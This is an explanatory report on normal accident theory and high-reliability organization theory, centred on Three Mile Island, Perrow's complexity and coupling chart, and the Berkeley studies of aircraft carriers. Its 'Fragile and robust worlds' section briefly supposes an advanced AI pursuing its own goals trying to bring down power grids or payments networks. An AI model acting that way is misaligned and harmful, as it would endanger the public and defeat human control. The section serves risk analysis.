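# Normal Accident Theory and High-Reliability Organization Theory: How Fragile Are Complex Systems?

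## The question and the terms it needs

In the 1980s, American social scientists developed two theories about what happens when people run dangerous technology, such as nuclear reactors, chemical plants or air traffic control. Normal accident theory holds that some of these systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them, because of the way their parts fit together. High-reliability organization theory holds that certain organizations have run hazardous systems for years with almost no serious failures, and that outsiders can find out how they do it. The second theory makes complex systems look much less fragile than the first does, at least when they are well run. Researchers have argued about the two theories since the early 1990s and have not settled the matter.

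### Where the two theories came from

Charles Perrow, a sociologist of organizations, developed normal accident theory from his analysis of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where much of a reactor core melted. He prepared a paper on the organizational side of the accident for President Carter's commission of investigation. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he argued that better training or equipment would not have prevented the accident, and that accidents of this kind were bound to happen at some plant at some time, even among the best plants. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999) extends the argument to petrochemical plants, aircraft, ships and space missions.

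In the book, Perrow uses "normal" to describe a property of the system, and explicitly not how often accidents happen. He points out that dying is normal for people, though each person does it only once. On this view system accidents are rare, but even one could be a catastrophe. In the earlier article, Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power before Three Mile Island, and expected about sixteen more within five years. The book's version is more cautious but much harder to test, because no number of years without an accident can disprove a prediction that one will happen "eventually".

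*The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) says the rival school formed at the University of California, Berkeley, two or three years after Perrow's book. Its founders were Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had once flown attack aircraft for the Marines, Karlene Roberts, who studied behaviour in organizations, and Gene Rochlin, a physicist by training. Karl Weick, an organizational theorist then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that the group looked for organizations that seemed prone to fail but had not, rather than starting from failures. It did its fieldwork on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a Californian power company.

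Scholars disagree about whether the two schools were ever really opposed. Bourrier credits the political scientist Scott Sagan, who published a book on nuclear weapons safety in 1993, with casting them as competing "pessimistic" and "optimistic" theories. La Porte rejected that reading and described the Berkeley work as a follow-up to Perrow's, but Perrow did not accept this description. La Porte had a point logically, because "every system of this kind will fail in the end" and "this crew has gone fifteen years without a disaster" can both be true. The real conflict, which neither statement is enough to settle, is over whether good organization can make failure so unlikely that its eventual occurrence stops mattering in practice.

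This is also why examples alone do little to settle the question. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, ask whether a plane crash shows that Perrow is right, or whether the long fall in the number of crashes shows that the Berkeley researchers are. They attribute much of the deadlock to loosely defined terms, so this report defines its terms first.

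### What counts as an accident

Perrow separates incidents from accidents by how far the damage spreads. An incident damages only a part or a single unit, while an accident damages a subsystem or the whole system and stops the system's output, or cuts it so much that someone must make prompt repairs. In a restaurant kitchen, a dead burner is an incident and a fire that closes the kitchen for the night is an accident. A near miss is an event that could have become an accident if a defence or luck had not stopped it, such as a pan fire that a cook covers with a lid in time.

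Perrow's theory is about only one of two kinds of accident, the system accident, which he also calls a normal accident. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. The other kind is the component failure accident, in which the failures follow one another in a sequence that the designers could foresee. For example, leaves block a gutter, water backs up under the roof, and the bedroom ceiling comes down.

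Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, an online guide to Perrow's book, retells his everyday example of a person trying to get to an interview. That morning, the coffee pot cracks. The car keys are locked inside, and the spare key is out on loan. The neighbour's car has a dead generator, and there is a bus strike. Each failure is trivial and could be worked around on its own, yet the person misses the interview. Perrow attributes this to how the failures combined, and thinks it is wrong to pick any one of them as the cause, as most people would.

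The distinction narrows the theory considerably. In *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopedia article, Perrow says that component failure accidents are vastly more frequent than system accidents and that people could prevent them. He also denies that the best-known disasters of the 1980s were true system accidents. He attributes the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill to large, avoidable mistakes. By his own account, then, not every headline disaster supports normal accident theory.

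### Complexity and coupling

Two properties make a system prone to system accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe as the potential for unfamiliar or unexpected interactions that the people in charge cannot see or cannot immediately understand. For example, an electrician long ago wired an upstairs socket and a garage socket in an old house to the same circuit. Someone plugs in a heater upstairs, the breaker trips, and two days later the food in the garage freezer has thawed.

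Perrow uses "complex" differently from its everyday sense. Building a fighter plane is complicated, but he classes it as linear, his term for systems whose steps follow a planned and visible order. An assembly line is the standard example because a fault in the middle does not interact with a fault near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one is more complex in his sense, whatever its size. The distinction is a matter of degree, since even the most complex systems have mostly linear interactions and only a few complex ones.

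The second property is tight coupling, or lack of slack, which means that what happens in one part quickly affects others and leaves little time or room to step in. If a traveller has only forty minutes between the last two flights of the day, a late departure on the first can leave them stranded overnight. A free afternoon between the flights would absorb the delay. According to Perrow's checklist for industrial systems, the work in a tightly coupled process cannot wait, the steps must come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there are few spare supplies or people. Most of the safety margins have to be built in from the start, because operators have little chance of improvising them later.

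In 1981 Perrow still used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" almost as synonyms, but in the book he treats them as separate dimensions. His example of a linear but tightly coupled system is a dam, where everyone understands what a crack means but may still be unable to stop what follows. Odd interactions happen all the time in a university, which is complex but loosely coupled, and people can respond by finding a substitute teacher or reversing a decision. Perrow expects system accidents only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants.

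Leveson and colleagues, who are mostly engineers, accept that complexity and coupling matter but object that Perrow defines both too vaguely. Engineers distinguish coupling in time from coupling through control, data or physical structure, and they choose how much of each to build in. That seems right, so a label such as "tightly coupled" fits a particular design better than a whole industry.

### Backups, hazards and risk

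The usual protection against failing parts is redundancy, which means having spare parts, people or channels that take over when the first one fails. The spare key in Perrow's story is one example, and having two people check the same valve is another. Redundancy works well against independent failures but badly against a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables both a part and its backup. For example, two alarm clocks that run off the same wall socket will both fail if the power goes out. The two schools disagree sharply over how much redundancy helps, and much of that disagreement is about how often backups are as independent as they look.

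A hazard is the harmful event or condition that people want to avoid; risk combines how likely it is with how bad it would be. A pan of hot oil on the stove is a hazard whether or not anyone gets hurt. The risk depends on who is in the kitchen, how close to the edge the handle is, and how severe the burn would be. Leveson and colleagues find that Perrow's scheme deals with likelihood and leaves the hazard out. Bakeries transform raw materials much as refineries do, but a bakery, however complex, could not destroy a suburb. Complexity and coupling may therefore indicate something about how readily a system fails, but they indicate little about how many people the failure would hurt.

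### Reliability is not safety

Reliability means doing the specified task consistently, while safety means freedom from unacceptable loss. People often confuse the two. A car with bad brakes can start reliably every morning and still be unsafe. Never taking it out of the garage would make it safe, but also useless. Leveson and colleagues give the industrial example of a plant that produces chemicals dependably while poisoning the people around it. The two aims can also conflict. An aircraft carrier would have fewer accidents if it let only its most experienced pilots land, and only in perfect weather, but it would then be a poor place to train for combat.

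The name "high-reliability organization" is confusing because the term mostly describes safety. It refers to an organization that runs a hazardous technology for long periods with almost no serious failures. Perrow's definition of an accident is open to a related complaint, since it begins with something failing, and losses can also occur when every part works as specified.

It is also unclear which organizations count as highly reliable. Roberts once proposed counting the times an organization could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the total is in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that almost every organization would pass, because in most hazardous work one can imagine a failure at every second of the day. They prefer to compare accident rates for a given activity over a common period. This test is better, but it requires records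 that outsiders often cannot get. For very rare disasters, even a complete record may contain too few cases to show whether an organization is safe or has just been lucky.

### Fragile and robust worlds

Whether an advanced AI could cause a catastrophe depends partly on the AI and partly on how fragile its targets are. Suppose an AI, pursuing its own goals or working for people who misuse it, tried to bring down an electricity grid or a payments network. If such systems are already close to failure, the AI would need fairly little capability, because a few faults in the right places would spread through the systems' own connections. If they are well defended and their operators recover quickly, the AI would need much more capability and would have to keep attacking while people repaired the damage. Two people who agree about everything an AI can do may therefore still disagree about the danger,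 because they disagree about how fragile these systems are.

The fragile-world assumption is the belief that a capable actor could cause a catastrophe fairly easily. The robust-world assumption is that even a very capable actor would find it hard. These are two ends of a scale, and a person may reasonably hold one about power grids and the other about food supply.

Two similar-sounding ideas differ from these. The EA Forum's entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* describes the first, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2019, as the view that at some level of technology civilization almost certainly gets destroyed unless people take extraordinary preventive measures. The second, from Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, is closer to Perrow. Manheim proposes that a certain type of complexity produces fragility, which can itself be a source of catastrophe and may be inevitable.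 This would make it one case of Bostrom's vulnerable worlds. Both hypotheses are about where technological development leads. The fragile-world assumption is narrower and concerns what a capable actor could do to the systems that exist when it acts.

Normal accident theory matches the fragile world only loosely, as high-reliability theory does the robust one. A system can be prone to accidents and still seldom produce a disaster, and Perrow himself stresses how hard it is to have a catastrophe. By his figures, Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted seventeen releases in the United States over twenty years with the same catastrophic potential, but none had the other conditions that Bhopal had. The wind has to blow the right way, and there must be people nearby who have had no warning. Conversely, a system can have an excellent record and still be fragile.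 In the Berkeley cases, a carrier's peacetime record is evidence about the troubles that peacetime brings, and weaker evidence about anything else.

Neither theory was written with an intelligent attacker in mind. Terrorism appears once in the 2001 article, in a list of possible additions to the set of risky systems, and La Porte published on airport security only in 2002, long after the original fieldwork. The failures in both literatures come mainly from worn parts, bad designs, weather and human error, none of which is deliberately timed. Perrow thinks catastrophes are rare because so many conditions must coincide by chance. That argument is weaker when an attacker can choose the night, wait for the right wind and decide which backup fails first.

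## How complexity and tight coupling are said to make accidents inevitable

Perrow's argument is easiest to follow in the accident that prompted it.

### Three Mile Island, step by step

The reactor had two loops of water. Water in the primary loop ran through the core under high pressure, carrying away heat. In a steam generator, the heat passed through metal tubes into clean water in the secondary loop, which boiled and drove the turbine. Problems developed quickly if the secondary loop stopped removing heat. Perrow notes that the steam generators in this design, made by Babcock & Wilcox, could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen and thirty minutes in two other firms' designs.

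On 28 March 1979, the plant's second reactor was running at 97% power (Lochbaum, 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). At 4 a.m. the pumps that fed the secondary loop stopped. *Book Review*, an Ohio University course's summary of Perrow's book, traces this to a leak of perhaps a cup of water inside the equipment that purified the secondary water. The leak probably set off a false signal. Staff had noticed water getting into this equipment before, but their repair had not worked.

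Emergency pumps started automatically, but two valves in their path were closed. Workers had shut them for a test two days earlier and had apparently forgotten to reopen them. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed. An operator confirmed that the pumps were running, but for eight minutes no one noticed that no water was getting through.

Meanwhile, the primary loop was heating up. Its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release some of it. The reactor then shut itself down, which stopped the chain reaction but not the heating, because the radioactive material left in the fuel keeps giving off heat for days. The relief valve should have closed once the pressure had dropped, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to drain out of the reactor.

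The plant had added a light for this valve to the control panel after the valve failed once before, but had chosen a cheap version that showed only whether a signal had gone to the valve, not whether the valve was open. The signal to close had gone out, so the operators believed the valve was shut. It stayed open for about two hours and twenty minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of coolant, a third of the total. According to *Book Review*, all four failures (the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light) happened within the first thirteen seconds.

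The operators' next step made things much worse. About two minutes in, more emergency pumps started forcing cold water into the primary loop. The operators were watching the pressurizer, a tank that cushions the loop against shocks and is normally half full of water and half full of steam. If it fills completely with water, which operators call "going solid", a sudden change in flow can break pipes. They had been trained to prevent this, and the water level was rising fast, so they cut back the emergency pumps.

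No instrument measured the water level in the core directly, so the operators had to infer it from the level in the pressurizer. This normally works, but that morning the falling pressure was letting water in the core turn to steam, which pushed water up into the pressurizer. The high level there led the operators to think they had too much water when the core was running short of it.

There were other clues, but each had an innocent explanation. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so its temperature was a poor guide. The operators read 230 degrees Fahrenheit on a display, while the computer printout, which was running an hour or so late, gave 285. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off. Later, when a pressure spike set off a safety system, they attributed it to "possibly instrument malfunction of some sort". Perrow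 thinks this was reasonable, because instruments were malfunctioning. After about two hours, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong, and the crew closed a second valve behind the stuck one. By then, the fuel was badly damaged, and over half of the core melted.

In the 2001 article, Perrow says that the staff would have easily handled any one of the four failures on its own. Three of them had happened before. A stuck relief valve is a nuisance if the panel shows that it is open, because an operator can close the valve behind it, and a misleading light does no harm while the valve works. Together, the stuck valve and the misleading light left a leak hidden, and the plant's other instruments also suggested that there was plenty of water. The closed valves probably contributed least to the damage, though they took up the crew's attention in the first minutes.

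Babcock & Wilcox blamed the operators, and so did the British energy secretary, who spoke of "stupid errors". IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident* recalls that people then routinely attributed accidents to faulty machines or lapses by operators. Perrow calls what the crew did a "retrospective error", meaning that it counts as an error only in hindsight. The crew had to decide about the pumps before they could know that the valve was open. He has a good case here, since some of the manufacturer's own experts also feared going solid in almost identical circumstances.

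### The chart

Perrow generalized from this accident with a chart with linear and complex interactions along one side and tight and loose coupling along the other. The table lists some of the systems he put in each quadrant.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
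| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices, most manufacturing | Universities, mines, research firms |

Nuclear plants are in the far corner of the quadrant for complex, tightly coupled systems. They are complex because unrelated parts sit close together, one component often serves several subsystems, and operators rely on indirect measurements, as they did with the pressurizer. They are tightly coupled because heat keeps building while operators decide what to do.

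Chemical plants are in this category partly because the people who run them do not fully understand the processes. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a collection of page-numbered extracts from Perrow's book, includes an engineer's account of one failure. The start-up procedure assumed that lowering the fuel gas pressure would directly lower a certain temperature. The engineers learned that this was untrue over part of the range only after the plant had been wrecked. When the engineer presented the case to colleagues, one said of his own, older plants, "I don't think anybody is sophisticated enough to operate the plant safely."

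Car manufacturing is in the opposite quarter, linear and loosely coupled. If one supplier fails, a firm can buy the part elsewhere or use a different material. Perrow considers mines fairly loosely coupled, since crews can seal off a damaged area and work elsewhere for a time, but somewhat complex, because gas and pressure move through the tunnels in ways that nobody can fully predict. Dams, whose failures are easy to understand but hard to stop, are linear and tightly coupled.

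Parts of a system can have a complex interaction just because they are close together, even if no designer connected them. In one of Perrow's cases, the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi that was wrongly marked on some charts. The scrape opened a gash where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, warmed up and flowed faster, leaked past a seal into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The crew sprayed water on the fire, and the water spread the oil.

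The chart rests on Perrow's judgement, and critics have charged that it does not match accident rates. A system's position on it can also change. Perrow says that air traffic control was more complex and more tightly coupled before better technology and separate lanes for aircraft gave controllers more leeway, and that jet engines are more linear than the piston engines they replaced. His claim that accidents are inevitable therefore applies to a system only as long as its design stays the same.

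Perrow also later limited the size of the systems his theory covers. Before the year 2000, many people feared that date errors in computers would set off failures around the world. Many computers did fail, but the failures stayed separate. Perrow found this reassuring and concluded that his theory suits single, hard-wired systems, such as one plant or one aircraft, better than the looser networks that connect them.

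### Why designers cannot check everything

In 1981 Perrow wrote that as plants get larger and more complex, the possible combinations of failures multiply until it is humanly impossible to protect against all of them. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. With 20 parts, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, which a careful team could go through in a few weeks. With 1,000 parts, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Checking one triple a minute, day and night, would take about 316 years.

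A plant with more parts is also more likely to have several faults at once. Suppose that each part is faulty one-thousandth of the time, independently of the others. Two or more parts will be faulty together about one moment in 5,000 in the 20-part system, and about a quarter of the time in the 1,000-part system. An operator at Three Mile Island similarly testified that, with one or two thousand valves in the plant, the staff expected to find one or two in the wrong position at times, for no good reason.

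These numbers count possible interactions, most of which are harmless. A faulty light in the car park and a sticky valve in the basement will probably never affect each other. According to *Book Review*, perhaps 99% of the interactions in a linear system are linear, compared with perhaps 90% in a complex one. If we apply those shares to the 499,500 pairs, the linear system has about 5,000 pairs that might interact in unexpected ways and the complex system has about 50,000, so the complex system's designers have ten times as many to look for.

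Designers could reduce the number of possible combinations by splitting the 1,000 parts into 50 sealed-off units of 20, which would leave only 9,500 pairs and 57,000 triples within the units. No real plant can be divided so cleanly, because the units have to exchange heat, power or information. Still, the number of combinations depends much more on how designers arrange the parts than on how many they use.

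The usual response to this problem is to train the operators, but training has the same limit. Perrow reports that the nuclear industry distinguished between accidents that designers had anticipated, which usually had one major cause, and "worst case" accidents, in which several things failed and no tested procedure existed. It trained operators only for the anticipated kind. He does not really blame the industry for this, since nobody can rehearse a nearly limitless list of accidents. But operators also learned from this training to look for a familiar explanation. One supervisor at Three Mile Island recalled that the crew knew they were facing something different, yet based each decision on something they already knew about.

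### Central command and local discretion

Perrow thinks that complex and tightly coupled systems place contradictory demands on the people in charge, so the organization may not be able to make up for what the designers did not foresee.

Tight coupling requires central command, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. Others have to follow their orders or procedures at once, without arguing. But in a complex system, the people closest to the equipment have the best chance of understanding an odd combination of small failures, so they need the freedom to try things and to ignore the manual when it is wrong.

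A system with only one of these properties can be organized to suit it. A dam can rely on central orders, and a university can let its departments make their own decisions. A nuclear plant needs both central control and local discretion, and Perrow holds that no organization can supply both at once. In the book he says of the nuclear case that "we could not find a way to have both". The 2001 article is a little softer, calling the combination difficult and perhaps impossible. He adds that designers and managers usually prefer to centralize, so risky systems tend to be too centralized.

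After the accident at Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox sent its customers new instructions that strongly favoured keeping the emergency pumps on, even at the risk of going solid. Such a rule would have saved the reactor at Three Mile Island. But several months later, following it proved dangerous at another plant, and the instructions were changed back to something closer to the old ones. The right action depended on which kind of leak the plant had, which operators could not learn from a rule written in advance.

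One reply is that the two demands conflict only if one person has to meet both at once. A group might follow strict orders in routine work and hand authority to whoever understands the problem when something strange happens. Perrow himself found chemical plant operators who overrode the central automatic controls and shut down sections by hand. He expected the tension there to be costly and permanent, but admitted that he did not know the industry well enough to be sure. His claim that nobody can manage both is therefore a prediction about organizations that researchers can test, much as the Berkeley group set out to do.

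### What "inevitable" can mean

Perrow claims that an accident is inevitable at some plant, at some time, not that every plant will have one.

Suppose that each plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and that the plants and years are independent. If 100 plants run for 40 years (4,000 plant-years), the chance that none has an accident is 0.9999 to the power of 4,000, or about 67%, which leaves about a 33% chance of at least one. A person who lives next to one of these plants for all 40 years faces only about a 0.4% chance of an accident there. After 30,000 plant-years, the chance of at least one accident across the industry is about 95%. It keeps rising towards 100% as long as the industry runs, even though each plant's annual risk stays the same.

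The theory is most plausible in this sense, but it depends on the yearly chance of an accident staying the same. Suppose the operators of the 100 plants learn from experience and halve the yearly chance every decade. The expected number of accidents is 0.1 in the first decade, 0.05 in the second, and so on, so the total never exceeds 0.2, however long the industry lasts. The chance of ever having an accident is therefore at most about 18%. Even over unlimited time, a small yearly risk does not guarantee an accident if people keep reducing it quickly enough.

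Perrow doubts that complex and tightly coupled systems can improve steadily, because each system accident is a new combination of failures, and fixing the causes of one does little to prevent the next. Some of his own examples do not support this view. He accepts that civil aviation has reduced its accident rate, and that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have become more linear or more loosely coupled. He also allows that people may eventually find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable.

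*Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short online comment on the book, objects that complexity and coupling cannot produce an accident by themselves. They are standing conditions and an accident is an event, so something has to fail first. This is correct, but Perrow assumes that designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings are never perfect, so some failure will always occur in a large system. Complexity and coupling then affect how far it spreads.

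There was also too little operating experience to settle the matter when he was writing. According to *Book Review*, the world had about 500 reactor-years of commercial experience at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, with fewer than 35 from plants of Three Mile Island's size. Even if such plants had an 8% chance of a meltdown each year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 35 reactor-years. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 with similar confidence would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown.

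### Most disasters are something else

System accidents are a small minority even in the industry that inspired the theory. *Book Review* gives Perrow's estimates for American nuclear power. Plants filed roughly 3,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and he thought about 90% were mere incidents. He attributed 5% to 10% of the remaining 300 to unexpected interactions. That makes 15 to 30 system accidents a year across the industry, almost all of which hurt nobody.

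Many well-known disasters fall outside the theory too. Besides Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez, Perrow excludes the Santa Barbara oil spill, the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, and the 1976 release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy. The Seveso release was easy to understand. The owners knew about the poison and had told plant officials to pay the neighbours promptly for farm animals that died. When a reactor vessel overheated on a weekend with nobody attending it, a safety device protected the plant by venting the dioxin over the town.

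Perrow gives several reasons why such accidents still happen. Managers push for more output, and investigators with an interest in the result blame the lowest-ranking person available, which saves the owners from an expensive redesign. Companies can also pass the costs of an accident on to the public. He describes a large reinsurer that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring carefully. It cut its inspectors, took on riskier properties, and still made more money after paying for the extra fires and explosions.

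These complaints about greed and power are familiar and can be made without normal accident theory. Perrow's distinctive claim is that some systems would continue to have accidents even if everyone behaved well. In what he calls the quintessential system accident, no designer, manager or operator does anything seriously wrong.

### What Perrow wanted done

Perrow concludes that if effort and good intentions are not enough, society has to change the systems or give some of them up. In the book's closing pages, he sorts technologies into those to "abandon", those to "redesign" whatever the short-run cost, and those to "regulate" even though regulation is imperfect. The choice depends on how much harm a system could do as well as on how easily it fails. Unpredictability is acceptable in a research firm, for example, because its accidents do not kill people nearby.

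Some of his proposals are modest. He wants companies to bear the full cost of their accidents, and dangerous plants to be smaller and further from cities. He points out that there is no engineering need to put pools of spent nuclear fuel on top of reactors. He also mentions Canadian reactors that are far less efficient than the American ones, which engineers had scaled up from a naval design, but reportedly safer and more forgiving.

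Abandonment is the most controversial remedy. In 1981 Perrow argued that the United States could manage without nuclear power, which supplied about 12% of its electricity, because utilities had more than twice that much spare capacity in other kinds of plant. But as *Book Review* observes, his definition of risk leaves out the ordinary harm from burning fossil fuels, because that harm is diffuse and happens by design. If a coal plant shortens lives through normal operation, the harm doesn't count as an accident in Perrow's sense. A comparison of nuclear power with fossil fuels has to include that harm, and his theory gives no way of counting it.

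Dulac and colleagues think that Perrow gives up too soon. They say he considers only redundancy as a way to make systems safer, though they agree that it adds complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove the hazard, use a safer material, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. They also do not need to foresee every accident to prepare for one, just as ships carry lifeboats although nobody can list every way a ship might sink.

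This criticism is partly unfair, because Perrow does recommend simpler and more loosely coupled designs. But it does weaken the word "inevitable". If a redesign can achieve nearly the same purpose, the accident was inevitable only once somebody had chosen the existing design, usually for efficiency. Perrow would probably agree, and he would add that the people who make these choices rarely live where an accident would harm them.

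### Was Three Mile Island preventable?

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputes the theory's strongest example. He argues that the accident was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense and that management failures, particularly failures to pass on information, readily explain it. He adds that this explanation takes the blame off the operators just as well as Perrow's does.

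Most of the supporting evidence is in Perrow's own article. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the same make of reactor as Three Mile Island, lost its feedwater, and its relief valve stuck open. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, describes an event that began almost exactly like the one at Three Mile Island. His crew also cut back the emergency pumps. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and since the reactor was at only about 9% power, the core was unharmed.

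An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox investigated and wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with this equipment. The memo moved slowly through the company to a manager in customer services, who did not reply for months. When a colleague asked him about it at the water cooler, he said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority named Michelson had described the same danger in a report, which said that pressure could rise in the pressurizer while falling in the core, and that operators could cut back the pumps by mistake. Babcock & Wilcox answered him nine months later, two months before the accident. The relief valve had also failed at least eleven times at other plants.

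Perrow argues in defence that warnings are obvious only afterwards. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and nobody could act on them all. The manager had other matters that seemed more urgent, and the company's experts honestly disagreed about the advice in the memo. Investigators also tend to find whatever they look for. Perrow says government inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before a gas leak in 1985, and afterwards called the plant an accident waiting to happen.

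Hopkins is probably right that the Three Mile Island accident was preventable, although this point about hindsight is a good one in general. The staff could have improved a light that failed to show whether a valve was open without picking the right warning out of thousands, especially since that type of valve kept sticking. The accident was also slower than the theory suggests. The fuel began to fail only about two hours in, so a crew that understood the problem as quickly as Derivan's would have saved the reactor. Perrow later conceded that people at all levels of the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents.

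It is harder to say whether Three Mile Island was a system accident. Perrow's definition requires an interaction that nobody anticipated. Michelson had anticipated this one, and the Davis-Besse crew had lived through most of it, so Three Mile Island does not qualify on a strict reading. It does qualify on a looser reading that requires only that the designers and the people in the control room did not expect the interaction. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins complains that the theory's concepts are too ill-defined to show what it covers, and the difficulty of classifying Three Mile Island, the theory's leading example, supports his complaint. He also argues that the theory applies to very few accidents and has little relevance to policy.

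Showing that one badly run plant had an avoidable accident does not refute the general claim that some accidents would happen even in well-run systems, though it does leave less evidence for it. Perrow could reply that every large organization mislays memos, so a warning will always get lost somewhere. This may well be true, but it locates the cause in how organizations behave, and Hopkins objects that recent versions of the theory that draw on interest groups and power have replaced the original rather than extended it.

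A better test would be an accident at a company with a good reputation. *Book Review* describes one at the Dresden 2 plant near Chicago, whose owner was then rated one of the two best-managed utilities in the country. After a steam valve malfunctioned and the reactor shut down, a stuck indicator made the operators think coolant was low. They added too much, and water got into the steam lines. When they briefly opened and closed a relief valve, the shock opened several safety valves, which had a design fault and did not close again. Steam poured into the containment building. The operators then blocked the automatic water spray, because the cold water would have damaged equipment. Pressure in the building reached 2.4 atmospheres, less than half the 5.1 it was designed to withstand. This accident looks much more like what Perrow had in mind, a chain of small faults and sensible decisions at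 a well-run plant.

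## How some organizations are said to keep failures rare

Perrow predicted that no organization could combine strict central control with freedom for the people closest to the equipment. The Berkeley researchers thought they had found several that did, and they spent years watching them work.

### The fieldwork and the figures

Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini summarized the project in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). The group studied three organizations: the American air traffic control system, the Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers Enterprise and Carl Vinson, and the Pacific Gas and Electric Company in California. At the power company, the group started with the departments that generated and distributed electricity, and later added the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

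The researchers chose these cases because they already believed them to be exceptionally reliable. According to Bourrier, they decided in advance which organizations qualified and never meant to find out by taking a large sample. They never counted NASA among them, for example.

The safety records were impressive. La Porte and Consolini report that air traffic controllers handled over 75 million aircraft a year for five years without a midair collision under positive control, meaning that controllers were directing the aircraft by radar. They also report over 16,000 arrested landings, or nearly 90 a day, in one six-month carrier deployment with no deck accident. In an arrested landing, a hook on the aircraft's tail catches a cable stretched across the deck. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) gives only 8,000 to 10,000 landings for a typical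 deployment of six to eight months, so the higher number may describe an unusually busy one.

La Porte's past as a Marine pilot helped the team get aboard the carriers, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. The project began with a one-day workshop on the Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organizations decided they faced much the same problems. Over three years, three senior researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the deck while another watched the bridge and the third learned in the tower how to launch and recover aircraft. Roberts recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use because they assume the researcher already knows the basics.

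The group published little about its methods, so outsiders can't easily check its observations. Bourrier, in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (2011), reports that Perrow accused the researchers of getting too close to the people they studied. The 1987 article gives him some grounds, since it appeared in a Navy journal, addressed the Navy as "our gracious host", and argued against cutting ships' time at sea. But the researchers would have struggled to see how a flight deck works without the Navy's trust, and accident reports, which Perrow relied on, have their own biases.

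### Constant training

One senior officer described an aircraft carrier by telling the researchers to imagine San Francisco airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side, where aircraft take off and land at the same time and the staff are twenty years old. Half of a carrier's officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew turns over in about forty months.

The Navy copes by training people constantly. Its manuals mostly record what has gone wrong before, and a senior chief said this knowledge "rarely helps when you really need it". Crews learn the rest by rehearsal. Before a deployment, they spend many weeks landing and moving single aircraft, and many more doing so on an increasingly crowded deck. Even parking aircraft is difficult. One of the researchers tried it on the scale model the crew uses for planning and jammed the deck so badly that a real crew would have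 had to push an aircraft into the sea.

The group also observed crews that had not practised enough. On a new carrier, the first crew could not park aircraft effectively. The deck model stood at right angles to the real deck and blocked the handling officer's view from his only window. On another ship, the Navy cut two weeks of training to save money. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise in mid-ocean, and the researchers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. These are only two cases, without accident counts, but they are some of the group's better evidence that practice matters, because the ships can be compared with others in the same navy that have the same ranks and rules.

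Rochlin and colleagues think the high turnover helps prevent complacency, because new officers question old habits and experienced chiefs have to defend them. But the same article says that air traffic control and power companies depend on stable teams with long experience, which suggests that neither high turnover nor stability is essential to reliability in general.

### People checking one another

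Crew members check each other's work, for example when they set the equipment that stops a landing aircraft. Four machines, called arresting-gear engines, control the cables, and crews have to set each one for the weight of the incoming aircraft. Setting an engine for too heavy an aircraft can pull out the tail hook, while setting it for too light an aircraft can let the plane roll off the end of the deck.

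Separate teams in separate compartments set the engines by hand. People at two other stations repeat the settings, and up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening on the communications network. The exchange sounds like meaningless chatter to an outsider. Experienced listeners don't follow every word either, but they know how the routine should sound and react when something doesn't fit.

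The separation protects the ship against some common-cause failures, because a mistake by one team affects only one engine. A wrong instruction from the tower could still affect all four engines, so the Navy has further checks there.

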